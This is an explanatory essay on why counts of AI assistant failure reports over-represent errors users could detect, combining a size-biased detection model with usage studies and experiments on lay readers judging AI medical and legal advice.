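# Why AI failure reports over-represent errors their users were competent to detect

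## From an AI error to a counted report

Much of what outsiders know about the errors of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini comes from failure reports. An error here is an answer that is wrong or misses what the user needed. A failure report is any record that a person made because an assistant failed, such as a complaint, a poor rating or an entry in a public database. People can report only the errors they notice. Assistants answer questions on almost any subject, and how easy an error is to notice depends on the subject and the person. A count of reports may therefore be a poor guide to the errors assistants make.

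Suppose a programmer runs a function that an AI assistant suggested, and it crashes with a message that gives the line number. She tells the assistant that the code does not work, perhaps clicks the thumbs-down, and gets a corrected version. Another user, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant wrongly says the two are safe together, when the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. He thanks the assistant and takes the tablets. Quite possibly nothing happens, and if he does bleed three weeks later, he and his doctor may well blame the warfarin, so this error goes unreported even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

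### The kinds of failure report

An in-chat complaint is a message in which the user objects to an answer. The company can count these complaints in its conversation logs, but outsiders usually cannot. A thumbs-down is a click on a button beneath an answer. It takes a second and often comes with no explanation. An app review is a public rating in an app store, usually with a comment, and it can be about the price or the login screen as easily as a wrong answer.

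Volunteers and editors compile public databases of AI incidents, mostly from news articles, and most wrong answers don't meet the criteria for inclusion. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that the database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. They also note that when an assistant has millions of monthly users, even a small probability of hallucination (a fluent but false statement) can affect thousands of people in much the same way, and editors then have to decide how to log the repeats.

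The remaining kind is the report that a company must file by law. The EU's AI Act requires these reports in two cases. Article 73 covers serious incidents with "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and policing, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. Article 55 covers serious incidents with general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", in practice the largest ones.

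The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify high-risk AI systems and set their providers' obligations. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products. The provision that sets the new dates does not mention the reporting duty in Article 73, but that duty can have little effect before the rules that define high-risk systems apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting.

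The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had already issued a template for reporting incidents with systemic-risk models in November 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

Mandatory reporting laws will not bring many everyday errors to light. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower still. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two state laws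 cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and that neither requires anyone to publish the reports.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to occur and be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it has to be created and survive (recording), and then reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database's editors or software have to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit their definition of an incident (scope). The biases at these stages multiply. Even if each filter passed half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would get through all six.

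The warfarin answer can drop out of the count at any of the six stages. If the patient takes the tablets and feels fine, there is an error but no harm for anyone to detect. If he bleeds and nobody thinks of the chat, the harm isn't attributed to the AI. If his pharmacist catches the mistake in time, the patient still has to keep the conversation and tell someone about it, a journalist has to find it worth a story, and a contributor has to submit the story to a database. The AI Incident Database might then accept the case as a near harm, while the OECD's monitor would treat it as a hazard, its separate category for events that could plausibly have led to harm.

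The resulting entry would probably also lack detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data and usually lacks sensitive material such as an AI agent's browsing history or written-out reasoning. If the chat also stayed private, a later reader could not check what the patient had asked.

A case study by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough sense of how few AI errors become counted reports. They estimate that in 2025 US users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matching entries for that year, six of them about individual people. The estimate is rough because they scaled it up from percentages that OpenAI had published about its own users. Many of those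 conversations may also have led to no injury that a newspaper could report, so not all of the gap is lost reports. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations, compared with 12 entries.

Two of the filters, detection and attribution, determine which errors users catch. To notice an error, a user has to see that something is wrong and that the fault is in the assistant's answer. Mengesha and colleagues start from harms, but a count of errors starts one step earlier, since most wrong answers harm nobody. The other four filters affect what happens to an error after someone has noticed it. They have almost no effect on a thumbs-down, because a single click records and submits the report.

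Errors lost at the noticing stage are also harder to recover. A user who noticed an error but didn't bother to report it can still mention it in a survey, but the warfarin patient, who never noticed the error, would say in the same survey that he was satisfied.

### The basic formula

Four quantities determine how many genuine errors end up as reports:

reports = N × e × d × r

N is the number of conversations. The error rate e is the share of conversations that contain an error, noticed or not. The detection rate d is the probability that the user notices an error, given that there is one, and the reporting rate r is the probability that a noticed error gets reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant holds a million conversations and errs in 10% of them, that users notice 32.5% of the errors, and that they report 1% of what they notice. The 100,000 errors then yield 325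 reports. (Users also complain about answers that were correct. A real count contains some of those complaints, and the formula leaves them out.)

Mengesha and colleagues use three factors instead of four: exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and the propensity for people to observe and report incidents. The last factor combines d and r. That is fine for many purposes, but d and r need to be separate here because a user's knowledge of the subject affects d in a way that it need not affect r.

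Most discussion of missing data in this field concerns N, the amount of deployment. Michael Santoro, an adviser to a joint project of the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, calls this the denominator problem. Nobody can turn a count of harms into a rate without knowing how many opportunities for harm there were. Santoro (2026) writes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may be better, or deployment may have doubled. These explanations correspond to e, r, d and N in the formula.

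Santoro adds, correctly, that the four cannot be distinguished from the data without a denominator, but a denominator accounts only for deployment. If the company in the example publishes its N of one million, the 325 reports fix only the product e × d × r, at 0.000325. With r still at 1%, that product is equally consistent with an assistant that errs in 5% of conversations and whose users notice 65% of its errors, and with one that errs in 32.5% of conversations and whose users notice 10%.

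Knowing d is not enough to find N either. Someone who knew that d was 0.325 and r was 0.01 could calculate from 325 reports that there were 100,000 errors, but not whether those errors occurred in one million conversations (an error rate of 10%) or a hundred million (0.1%).

Self-driving cars are Santoro's example of a field that largely avoids the denominator problem, since regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. People also notice crashes, and US rules require companies to report them, so d and r should both be high. The makers of chat assistants can count N on their own servers and could publish it, but their logs don't record which errors users failed to notice.

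N depends on the unit counted. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers every output of a model, every clinical decision that a model informed, and every patient encounter in which a model was running. Each would give a different rate for the same harms. A chat service could likewise count messages, conversations or users. In the formula here, N is the number of conversations.

### Why reported errors are the easier ones to notice

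The value d is an average over errors that each have their own probability of being noticed. That probability is close to one for code that crashes on the first run and close to zero for the warfarin answer. This variation changes the mix of errors in reports, and a short calculation gives the size of the change.

Let f(d) be the share of all errors that have detection probability d, and let r be the same for every noticed error. An error with detection probability d then enters the reports with probability d × r. Averaged over all errors, the probability of entering the reports is r × E[d], where E[d] is the mean detection rate. The share of *reported* errors that have detection probability d is therefore

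g(d) = d × r × f(d) / (r × E[d]) = d × f(d) / E[d]

The reporting rate cancels. To get the mean detection rate among reported errors, multiply g(d) by d and add up over all values of d:

mean d among reported errors = E[d²] / E[d] = E[d] + Var(d) / E[d]

The last step uses the definition of the variance, Var(d) = E[d²] − E[d]². Unless every error is equally easy to notice, this variance is positive, and reported errors are on average easier to notice than errors in general by Var(d) / E[d]. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. For the same reason, a survey of bus passengers overstates how full the buses are, because crowded buses supply more of the respondents.

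If half of the 100,000 errors have d = 0.6 and the other half have d = 0.05, the mean is the 0.325 used above. With r at 1%, the 50,000 easy errors produce 300 reports and the 50,000 hard ones produce 25, so easy errors make up 92% of reports. The mean detection rate among reported errors is the mean of d² divided by the mean of d. The mean of d² is (0.36 + 0.0025) / 2 = 0.18125, and dividing by 0.325 gives about 56%, compared with 32.5% for all errors. Of the 67,500 errors that nobody noticed, 70% are hard.

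The spread of d drives the result, as a comparison of different splits with the same mean makes plain:

| d of the easy half | d of the hard half | Mean d, all errors | Mean d, reported errors | Easy errors' share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.56 | 92% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 100% |

All four rows produce the same 325 reports, so we can't tell from the total which row is true. The bottom row is the biggest problem because errors that users never notice add nothing to the count, which would be the same if there were five million of them instead of 50,000.

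Treating r as constant is a simplification. It might be higher for hard errors, which would reduce the distortion. Someone who discovers that a medical answer was dangerous has more reason to complain than someone whose code crashed but was fixed thirty seconds later. If r varies, the mean detection rate among reported errors becomes E[d² × r] / E[d × r]. With the numbers above, users would need to report the hard errors they notice at 12 times the rate of the easy ones (0.6 / 0.05) for the two halves to supply equal numbers of reports. If instead the users who notice more errors also report a larger share of those they notice, the distortion gets worse.

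Part of this argument needs no data about AI. Reports of genuine errors contain only errors that somebody noticed, so the inequality follows once d varies. But it takes evidence to show how much d varies, and with what. If coding and medicine each had the same mixture of easy and hard errors, reports would understate the errors in both fields by the same factor, and a comparison between the fields would be accurate. But if the 50,000 easy errors were all in coding and the 50,000 hard ones all in medicine, coding would have 300 reports and medicine 25 for the same number of errors. Detection bias, the distortion that arises because detection rates differ between errors, users and domains, makes a comparison misleading when d differs between the things compared.

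The claim that reports over-represent the errors their users were competent to detect means that d rises with domain competence, the user's knowledge of the subject asked about. This is plausible, but the algebra does not guarantee it. Experts may ask harder questions than beginners, and even experts can have difficulty spotting a wrong answer to a hard question.

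## Do people ask assistants what they cannot check?

One argument is that users must detect few errors in any domain, because people who already know an answer have no reason to ask for it. If this is right, the typical user is a poor judge of the answers, and failure reports miss most errors in every domain.

Usage data support the claim that, in some domains, people ask assistants about things they cannot check often enough to distort counts of reported errors. There is little support in the data for the stronger claim that people ask mainly about such things, but most of the argument about detection bias depends only on the weaker one.

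### Advice as a credence good

Economists classify goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before the purchase, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. A dress is a search good because the buyer can try it on in the shop, while a tin of tuna is an experience good. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which a buyer cannot judge even after using them, at least not without paying for more information. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix is diseased, though the patient feels the same afterwards either way.

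An assistant's answers fall into all three categories. Someone who asks for a wedding toast can judge it by reading it, and someone who asks for a recipe can judge it after cooking and eating the dish. The warfarin answer is a credence good, since a patient who takes both drugs and feels fine still has little evidence that the answer was correct.

People often cannot check the advice they get. Luck affects how things turn out, so a good outcome is weak evidence of good advice, and the person who follows the advice never sees what would have happened otherwise. If an assistant tells a dismissed employee to accept a £10,000 settlement, for example, she will probably never know whether a tribunal would have awarded her £25,000.

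Darby and Karni recognised that experience goods are hard to distinguish from credence goods when quality becomes apparent only after a long delay. A wrong answer about a tax deduction may come to light in an audit two years later. By then the taxpayer may not remember where she got the idea, so even if she notices the error, she may never report it as an AI's.

Whether an answer is a credence good also depends on who receives it. A pharmacist would reject the warfarin answer on reading it. To establish how many answers went to people who could not judge them, we would therefore need to know who was asking and why, as well as what topics they asked about.

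### Two reasons for asking

People ask assistants for things they don't know and for things they could do themselves but would rather not. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, quotes an example of each in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study based on interviews from December 2025. An American freelancer credited Claude with piecing together a medical history, which led to the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. An Israeli lawyer used AI to review contracts and save time.

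The freelancer probably couldn't have judged the medical reasoning unaided. Questions like this lower the average d, since someone who doesn't know enough to answer a question often doesn't know enough to assess the answer. The lawyer's questions don't have this effect, because a lawyer can recognise a misread clause.

The lawyer may not look for errors in a summary of a forty-page contract, because checking it properly means reading the contract, which is the work the lawyer wanted to avoid. The lawyer also worried about losing the ability to read without help. Even while that ability is intact, the wish to save labour weakens the incentive to check, so experts can miss errors they are competent to detect.

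### Producing an answer and checking it

People who ask because they don't know the answer may still be able to check it. Someone who has never written code can see that a program doesn't run. Someone who can't draw can see that the assistant has drawn a hand with six fingers, and a person stuck on a sudoku can confirm a completed grid in a minute or two.

What matters is verifiability, meaning how cheaply and surely a person can check an answer in a given domain. The inference from "could not have answered" to "cannot check" works only where checking takes the same knowledge as producing. The two abilities can come apart in both directions:

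| | The user can easily check the answer | The user cannot easily check it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user could have produced it** | An edited version of the user's own email | The sum of 5,000 receipts, unless the user adds them up again |
| **The user could not have produced it** | A program that crashes | A translation into a language the user does not read |

The warfarin question belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, although the patient could get the knowledge he lacks by reading the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet or ringing a pharmacist. Either takes little effort, but he has to think of doing it, and a confident answer gives him no reason to.

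Not all code belongs in the bottom left-hand cell. A script that crashes is easy to reject, but one that runs and leaves out the last row of a spreadsheet looks just like one that works. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites reports that end-user programmers, who write small programs to support some other job, merely "eyeball" what the AI gives them. Some researchers suspect that this makes such users even more overconfident in their programs. How easily users can check an answer therefore varies within a domain as well as between domains, and coding errors are easy to notice mainly when they stop the code from running.

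### What people ask about

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations on the consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, with one message taken from each. AI models sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read them. The sample leaves out deleted chats and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. If people are more likely to delete their most private questions, the sample will undercount questions about health, money and the law.

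The study sorts messages by what the user wanted. In Asking messages (49%), the user wanted information or advice. In Doing messages (40%), the user wanted the assistant to produce something, such as an email or code. In Expressing messages (11%), the user shared a view or feeling and wanted neither.

Asking and Doing are not categories of what users can check, so the 49% classed as Asking isn't the share of questions that users can't check. The classifier's instructions list both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about what to look for in a health plan as examples of Asking. A user can check the answer about Lincoln with one web search but may not discover for years that the advice about a health plan was bad. Translation would normally count as Doing because it produces an output, but a user who can't read the target language can't check it.

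The topics are more informative. Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of conversations as Practical Guidance, Seeking Information or Writing. By mid-2025, Writing made up 24% of messages, and about two-thirds of those were requests to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text that the user had supplied. Translation aside, these users have the original in front of them and can often tell whether the new version has changed its meaning, so the strong premise fails for a large share of use.

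Practical Guidance, at about 29% of messages, gives more support to the idea that people ask what they cannot check. More than a third of that category, or about 10% of all messages, is tutoring or teaching, and people who ask for a lesson presumably haven't mastered the subject. Creative ideas and questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care together make up roughly another tenth of all messages. Users don't need expertise to reject a dull idea for a birthday party, but many of the health questions will resemble the warfarin question.

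Many users in computer-related jobs evidently used ChatGPT within their own field, since Technical Help made up 37% of their work messages. Asking made up 47% of their work messages, compared with 32% among users in non-professional jobs such as clerical and service work. These figures count against the idea that people ask because they are ignorant. A programmer who asks why a query is slow may not know the answer, but can usually test it.

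Chatterji and colleagues also used a classifier to judge from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. Signs of satisfaction outnumbered those of dissatisfaction by more than seven to one for Self-Expression, but by only 2.7 to one for Technical Help and 1.7 to one for Multimedia, which is mostly images. The ratio was also higher for Asking messages than for Doing messages. Detection bias would produce this pattern, since users can see a botched image or run a faulty script, but so would ChatGPT being worse at images and code. Satisfaction depends on both the error rate (e) and the detection rate (d), and the ratio can't separate them.

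Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in November 2025 for the *Economic primitives* edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies on how people use Claude. It had Claude estimate from each transcript whether the user could have completed the task without help. Claude estimated that the user could have done so in 88% of conversations overall, 82% of those in a large group of software requests, and 96% of those seeking help with everyday personal tasks.

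The 88% figure does not refute the strong premise, because it can't quite be taken at face value and because being able to do a task is not quite the same as being able to check it. Claude had to guess people's abilities from what they typed, and Anthropic claims only that such measures are accurate in direction. A person who "could do it alone" might also need a long time. Claude estimated that a task would take 3.1 hours on average without AI, and few people will spend that long redoing a task to see whether the assistant got it right.

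More importantly, the measure describes the rows of the table above, whereas d depends on the columns. Users were less able to do the software tasks alone than the personal ones, so if they could check only what they could produce, they would miss a larger share of the software errors. But users can see that a program fails to run even if they couldn't have written it. Claude also rated its own work as successful in 61% of the software conversations, compared with 78% of the personal ones. Software may therefore produce many reports both because it contains more errors and because users notice a larger share of them.

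*Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of the Index, found that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays (Anthropic, 2026). Claude also rated the tasks as slightly harder for a person to do without AI. Part of the growth in personal use came from sports results and product comparisons, so it need not mean that people are asking more questions whose answers they cannot check.

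The June 2026 edition is more informative about the questions most relevant here. Anthropic (2026) classified the main output of each conversation in its chat product and in Cowork, a product for longer, multi-step tasks. Explanations made up 17% of conversations and guidance 11%, and more than 80% of the guidance conversations were personal. At weekends, use shifted from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

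Most people who ask about their own symptoms or tax returns are probably not nurses or accountants. People who use assistants for professional work may be better able to check the answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions in a study of researchers. A scientist who analyses her own data has a good chance of spotting an implausible result, although she could still miss a subtle statistical mistake.

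None of these usage figures measures what the user knew about the subject. Research on AI fluency, or skill in working with an assistant, has the same gap. Potts and Sudhof (2026) state in *A paradox of AI fluency* that they did not measure users' expertise in the domains of their tasks. The logs also don't record what users do outside the chat, so a user who reads a medical answer and then calls her doctor leaves the same transcript as one who reads it and takes the tablets. A survey could ask people whether they checked an answer about health, law or money elsewhere, but it would have to ask about particular answers, because someone who says that she "usually" checks may be thinking of the few answers that already looked wrong.

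### Confidence and the decision to check

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues studied a related decision in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). They surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for a task. Akgun and Toker explain in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) that the survey asked separately how confident workers were in their ability to do the task without AI and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. It also asked how confident they were that the AI could do the task.

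Workers who were more confident in themselves, on either measure, reported more critical thinking, while those who were more confident in the AI reported less. General trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking, so the relevant belief seems to be about how well the AI can do the particular task.

The same survey also suggests that many people who use AI to save labour spend some of the saved effort on checking. According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that AI shifts critical thinking from producing material towards verifying information, integrating the AI's responses and overseeing the task.

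If more competent users are also more confident in themselves, these results imply a wider gap in detection rates than knowledge alone would produce. To notice an error, a user usually has to examine the answer and then recognise what is wrong with it. As an invented example, suppose an expert examines 60% of answers closely and recognises 80% of the errors in them, while a beginner examines 30% and recognises 20%. The expert then notices 48% of all errors and the beginner 6%. That is an eightfold difference, whereas the difference in recognition alone would be fourfold.

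But confidence may not track competence very closely. An overconfident beginner might examine every answer and still miss the errors. The survey relied on workers' accounts of their own thinking, and critical thinking is broader than checking for mistakes. Its results are also correlations, so perhaps checking a lot makes people confident. And it covered people at work, who mostly know something about their jobs. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which summarises a research workshop, extends the concern to everyday decisions, where people may disengage if they have little confidence in a domain. That seems likely to apply to medical and legal questions too, but the survey doesn't establish it. Experiments that plant errors in answers and record who notices them are better evidence on d.

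### How much of the premise the argument needs

The importance of the strong premise depends on what we want from the counts. Take the detection rates from the earlier example, and suppose that users notice 60% of the errors in answers they can check and 5% of the errors in answers they can't. The reporting rate is the same for both. The results then vary with the share of errors that users can't check:

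| Share of errors users cannot check | Mean d, all errors | Those errors' share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 0.4% |
| 12% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 8% |
| 80% | 16% | 25% |

The 12% row uses the share of conversations in which Claude estimated that the user could not have done the task alone. The figure is only illustrative, because a user who cannot do a task may still be able to check it, and errors may be more common in these conversations.

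Estimates of the total number of errors depend heavily on the strong premise. Users notice about one error in six if 80% of errors are beyond their ability to check, but more than half if only 12% are. Someone who assumes the strong premise without evidence could therefore estimate several times more hidden errors than there are.

Comparisons between domains are different. A checkable error is 12 times as likely to be reported as an uncheckable one, however common uncheckable errors are. When uncheckable errors are rare, they account for very few reports, about one in 90 in the 12% row.

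Comparisons between domains are unreliable even if only some people ask assistants questions whose answers they cannot check, and it is hard to doubt that some do. People routinely ask about medicine, tax and investments, and many of them have no training in these subjects. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, so even a topic with 1% of the traffic would receive 26 million a day.

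The strong premise, that people mostly ask assistants what they cannot check, has much less support. A lot of what people ask for is editing, programming or other work that they can inspect, and many of them are experts in the subject. The usage data don't refute the premise outright, since nobody has measured what share of answers users could check. But the claim that users cannot detect most of an assistant's errors needs evidence from detection rates, because asking for help doesn't show that someone would miss the errors in it.

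## What lets a user notice an error

Users notice errors in three ways. They may already know enough about the subject to see that an answer is wrong. The answer may contain a sign of the error, such as a contradiction or an implausible claim. Or they may act on the answer and later see something go wrong. The detection rate d for an error depends on which of these ways are available to the user and whether the user makes use of them.

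### Knowledge and signs

Prior knowledge is the most direct way to notice an error, and it is how a pharmacist would reject the warfarin answer. It is also often the only way to notice an omission, because nothing in the text shows that information is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge an AI system's answers about papers they had written themselves. Some of the scientists worried that readers who did not know a paper would not notice when the system had ignored an important section.

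Other errors are visible in the answer itself. In one answer, the same system expanded the acronym BVI, which stands for "blade vortex interaction", as "Boundary Value Problem". A reader who knows nothing about acoustics could notice this error by checking the initials against the acronym.

Many users seem to rely on such signs. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 users of AI models, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content. Another 5% relied on intuition and common sense.

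Users can also check an answer elsewhere, but many do so only when something prompts them. In the same survey, 38% said they always checked the AI's answers, 51% said they checked some and 11% said they never did. One of the selective checkers explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". A user like this doesn't notice an error that looks right, and so has no reason to look it up.

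The 38% is probably too high, because some participants who said they always checked also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

### Why a crash is easier to trace than bad advice

A user can also discover a wrong answer through its consequences, but only if a consequence occurs, she sees it, and she connects it with the answer.

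When a program crashes, a programmer can trace the error to an AI's code in about a minute. The program worked until she pasted in the new function. She can confirm the cause by taking the function out, which stops the crash, and putting it back, which makes the crash return. The chat that produced the function is still open in another window.

If an assistant tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, the patient can't check this by taking it and seeing what happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 such patients take ibuprofen for three weeks, and that this raises the number who have a serious bleed from two to four. The other 996 see nothing wrong. None of the four can tell whether he would have bled anyway, so even one who remembers the advice and blames it has only an even chance of being right.

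Bad tax advice can leave firmer evidence, because the tax office will state in a letter exactly which deduction was wrong. But the letter may come too late for the taxpayer to trace the mistake to the assistant. If the assistant instead fails to mention a deduction she could have claimed, she loses money and probably never gets a letter.

Users who discover an error late are also unlikely to make some kinds of report. For example, the thumbs-down button is beneath the original answer, in a conversation the user closed long ago, and few people will go back to find it.

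Participants in the experiments below judged each answer on the spot, so the experiments cover only knowledge, signs and immediate checking. They can't show how many errors people discover weeks or years later.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to object

A user who objects to many answers may know a lot, or she may just be suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well she can tell wrong answers from correct ones and how readily she calls an answer wrong.

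The theory assumes that each answer arouses some suspicion in the reader, who calls it wrong if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Calling a wrong answer wrong is a hit, and calling a correct answer wrong is a false alarm. Greater knowledge widens the gap in suspicion between wrong and correct answers, so she can score more hits without more false alarms. Greater distrust lowers her threshold, which produces more hits but also more false alarms.

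In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for correct answers and on s for wrong ones, so s measures the reader's ability. If t is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

hit rate = Φ(s − t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

The hit rate is the detection rate d. The table applies these formulas to three invented readers. Each reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and complains whenever she thinks an answer is wrong.

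| Reader | s | t | Hit rate (d) | False-alarm rate | Complaints | Share of complaints that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 129 | 53% |
| Trusting novice | 0.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 7% | 76 | 21% |
| Suspicious novice | 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 50% | 519 | 13% |

The suspicious novice catches as many errors as the expert, but she also objects to half of the correct answers. She makes 69 justified complaints and 450 mistaken ones. Anyone who counted her complaints without checking them would conclude that the assistant was wrong more than half the time.

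False alarms matter even when they are rare, because correct answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. The basic formula left them out. If a is the false-alarm rate and users report justified and mistaken objections at the same rate r, then

complaints = N × r × (e × d + (1 − e) × a)

In the first example, a million conversations with an error rate of 10% produced 325 genuine reports. If users also object to 5% of the correct answers, they send in another 450 reports, and 58% of all reports are then mistaken.

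An experiment on noticing errors has to include correct answers. If participants see only wrong ones, a novice who doubts every answer gets the same score as an expert.

### Lay readers of medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer, and 44% of the answers fell into the low-accuracy group. The researchers then asked 96 lay people to read ten answers each, without telling them who or what had written any of them. The answers were drawn at random from 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by doctors.

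The participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. In the theory's terms, they had a hit rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which imply an s of about 0.5, the value the table uses for novices. So they could only slightly distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and they seldom rejected either.

Even this slight ability is uncertain. Shekar and colleagues report only one statistically significant difference in these validity judgements, between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers. The 13% may also slightly understate the participants' ability. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy if three physicians marked it "Maybe" and the fourth marked it "Yes", and a lay person who accepts such an answer hasn't clearly missed an error.

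Participants judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, the lowest share, but physicians who rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than even the inaccurate AI ones (3.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.48). Some of them probably took clumsy writing as a sign of error. If so, they would tend to reject correct answers that are badly written and miss errors in well-written ones.

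Such influences seem to affect physicians too. Those who knew which answers came from the AI rated them significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness than those who didn't know. The label may have lowered their threshold for finding fault, but the two groups were made up of different physicians, which could explain some of the difference.

GPT-3 is now very old, and the participants were imagining themselves as patients. Someone with a real symptom might read more carefully and know more about her condition, but she might also be more eager to believe good news. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

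### Lay readers of legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. Participants read short answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o had written one answer and a specialist lawyer had written the other.

In two of the experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9. When they didn't know the source, they gave the AI's advice higher ratings both times, by 7.23 to 6.74 and by 7.08 to 6.82. When told the source, they rated the two kinds of advice about the same.

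In the remaining experiment, 110 people tried to tell the lawyers' answers from the AI's. Schneiders and colleagues scored them using signal detection theory, so a general tendency to guess "lawyer" or "AI" would not affect the result. The score, the area under the curve, was 0.59, which means that the average participant, given one text by a lawyer and one by the AI, would correctly identify the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

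Schneiders and colleagues measured whether people could tell that legal advice came from an AI, which is different from noticing errors in it. They did not check whether the advice was accurate, so participants' preference for the AI's answers may have been sensible. The experiments do show that lay people are willing to act on legal advice they have little means of judging.

In one example, a man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI repeated that name and described the offence as obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaches of the traffic orders that apply to particular roads. The two answers disagree about what the father was accused of, but a reader who saw only one would find no sign of the disagreement in the text.

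### Small errors, large errors and search results

Whether people notice an error also depends on how wrong the answer is. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write a correct answer, a slightly false one and a very false one for each of 54 general questions. They then asked 560 US adults to each rate the accuracy of nine answers, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

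Some participants saw only the question and the answer. Others also saw the top three Google results for the question, and a further group had to run a web search themselves. The average ratings were as follows:

| What participants had | Correct answers | Slightly false answers | Very false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| The answer and three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
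| The answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without help, lay participants could tell correct, slightly false and very false answers apart. But they rated even the very false answers at the middle of the scale, and the slightly false ones only a third of a point below the correct ones. They were also less confident in their ratings of the slightly false answers than in their other ratings. A person who is vaguely unsure about an answer seems unlikely to report it.

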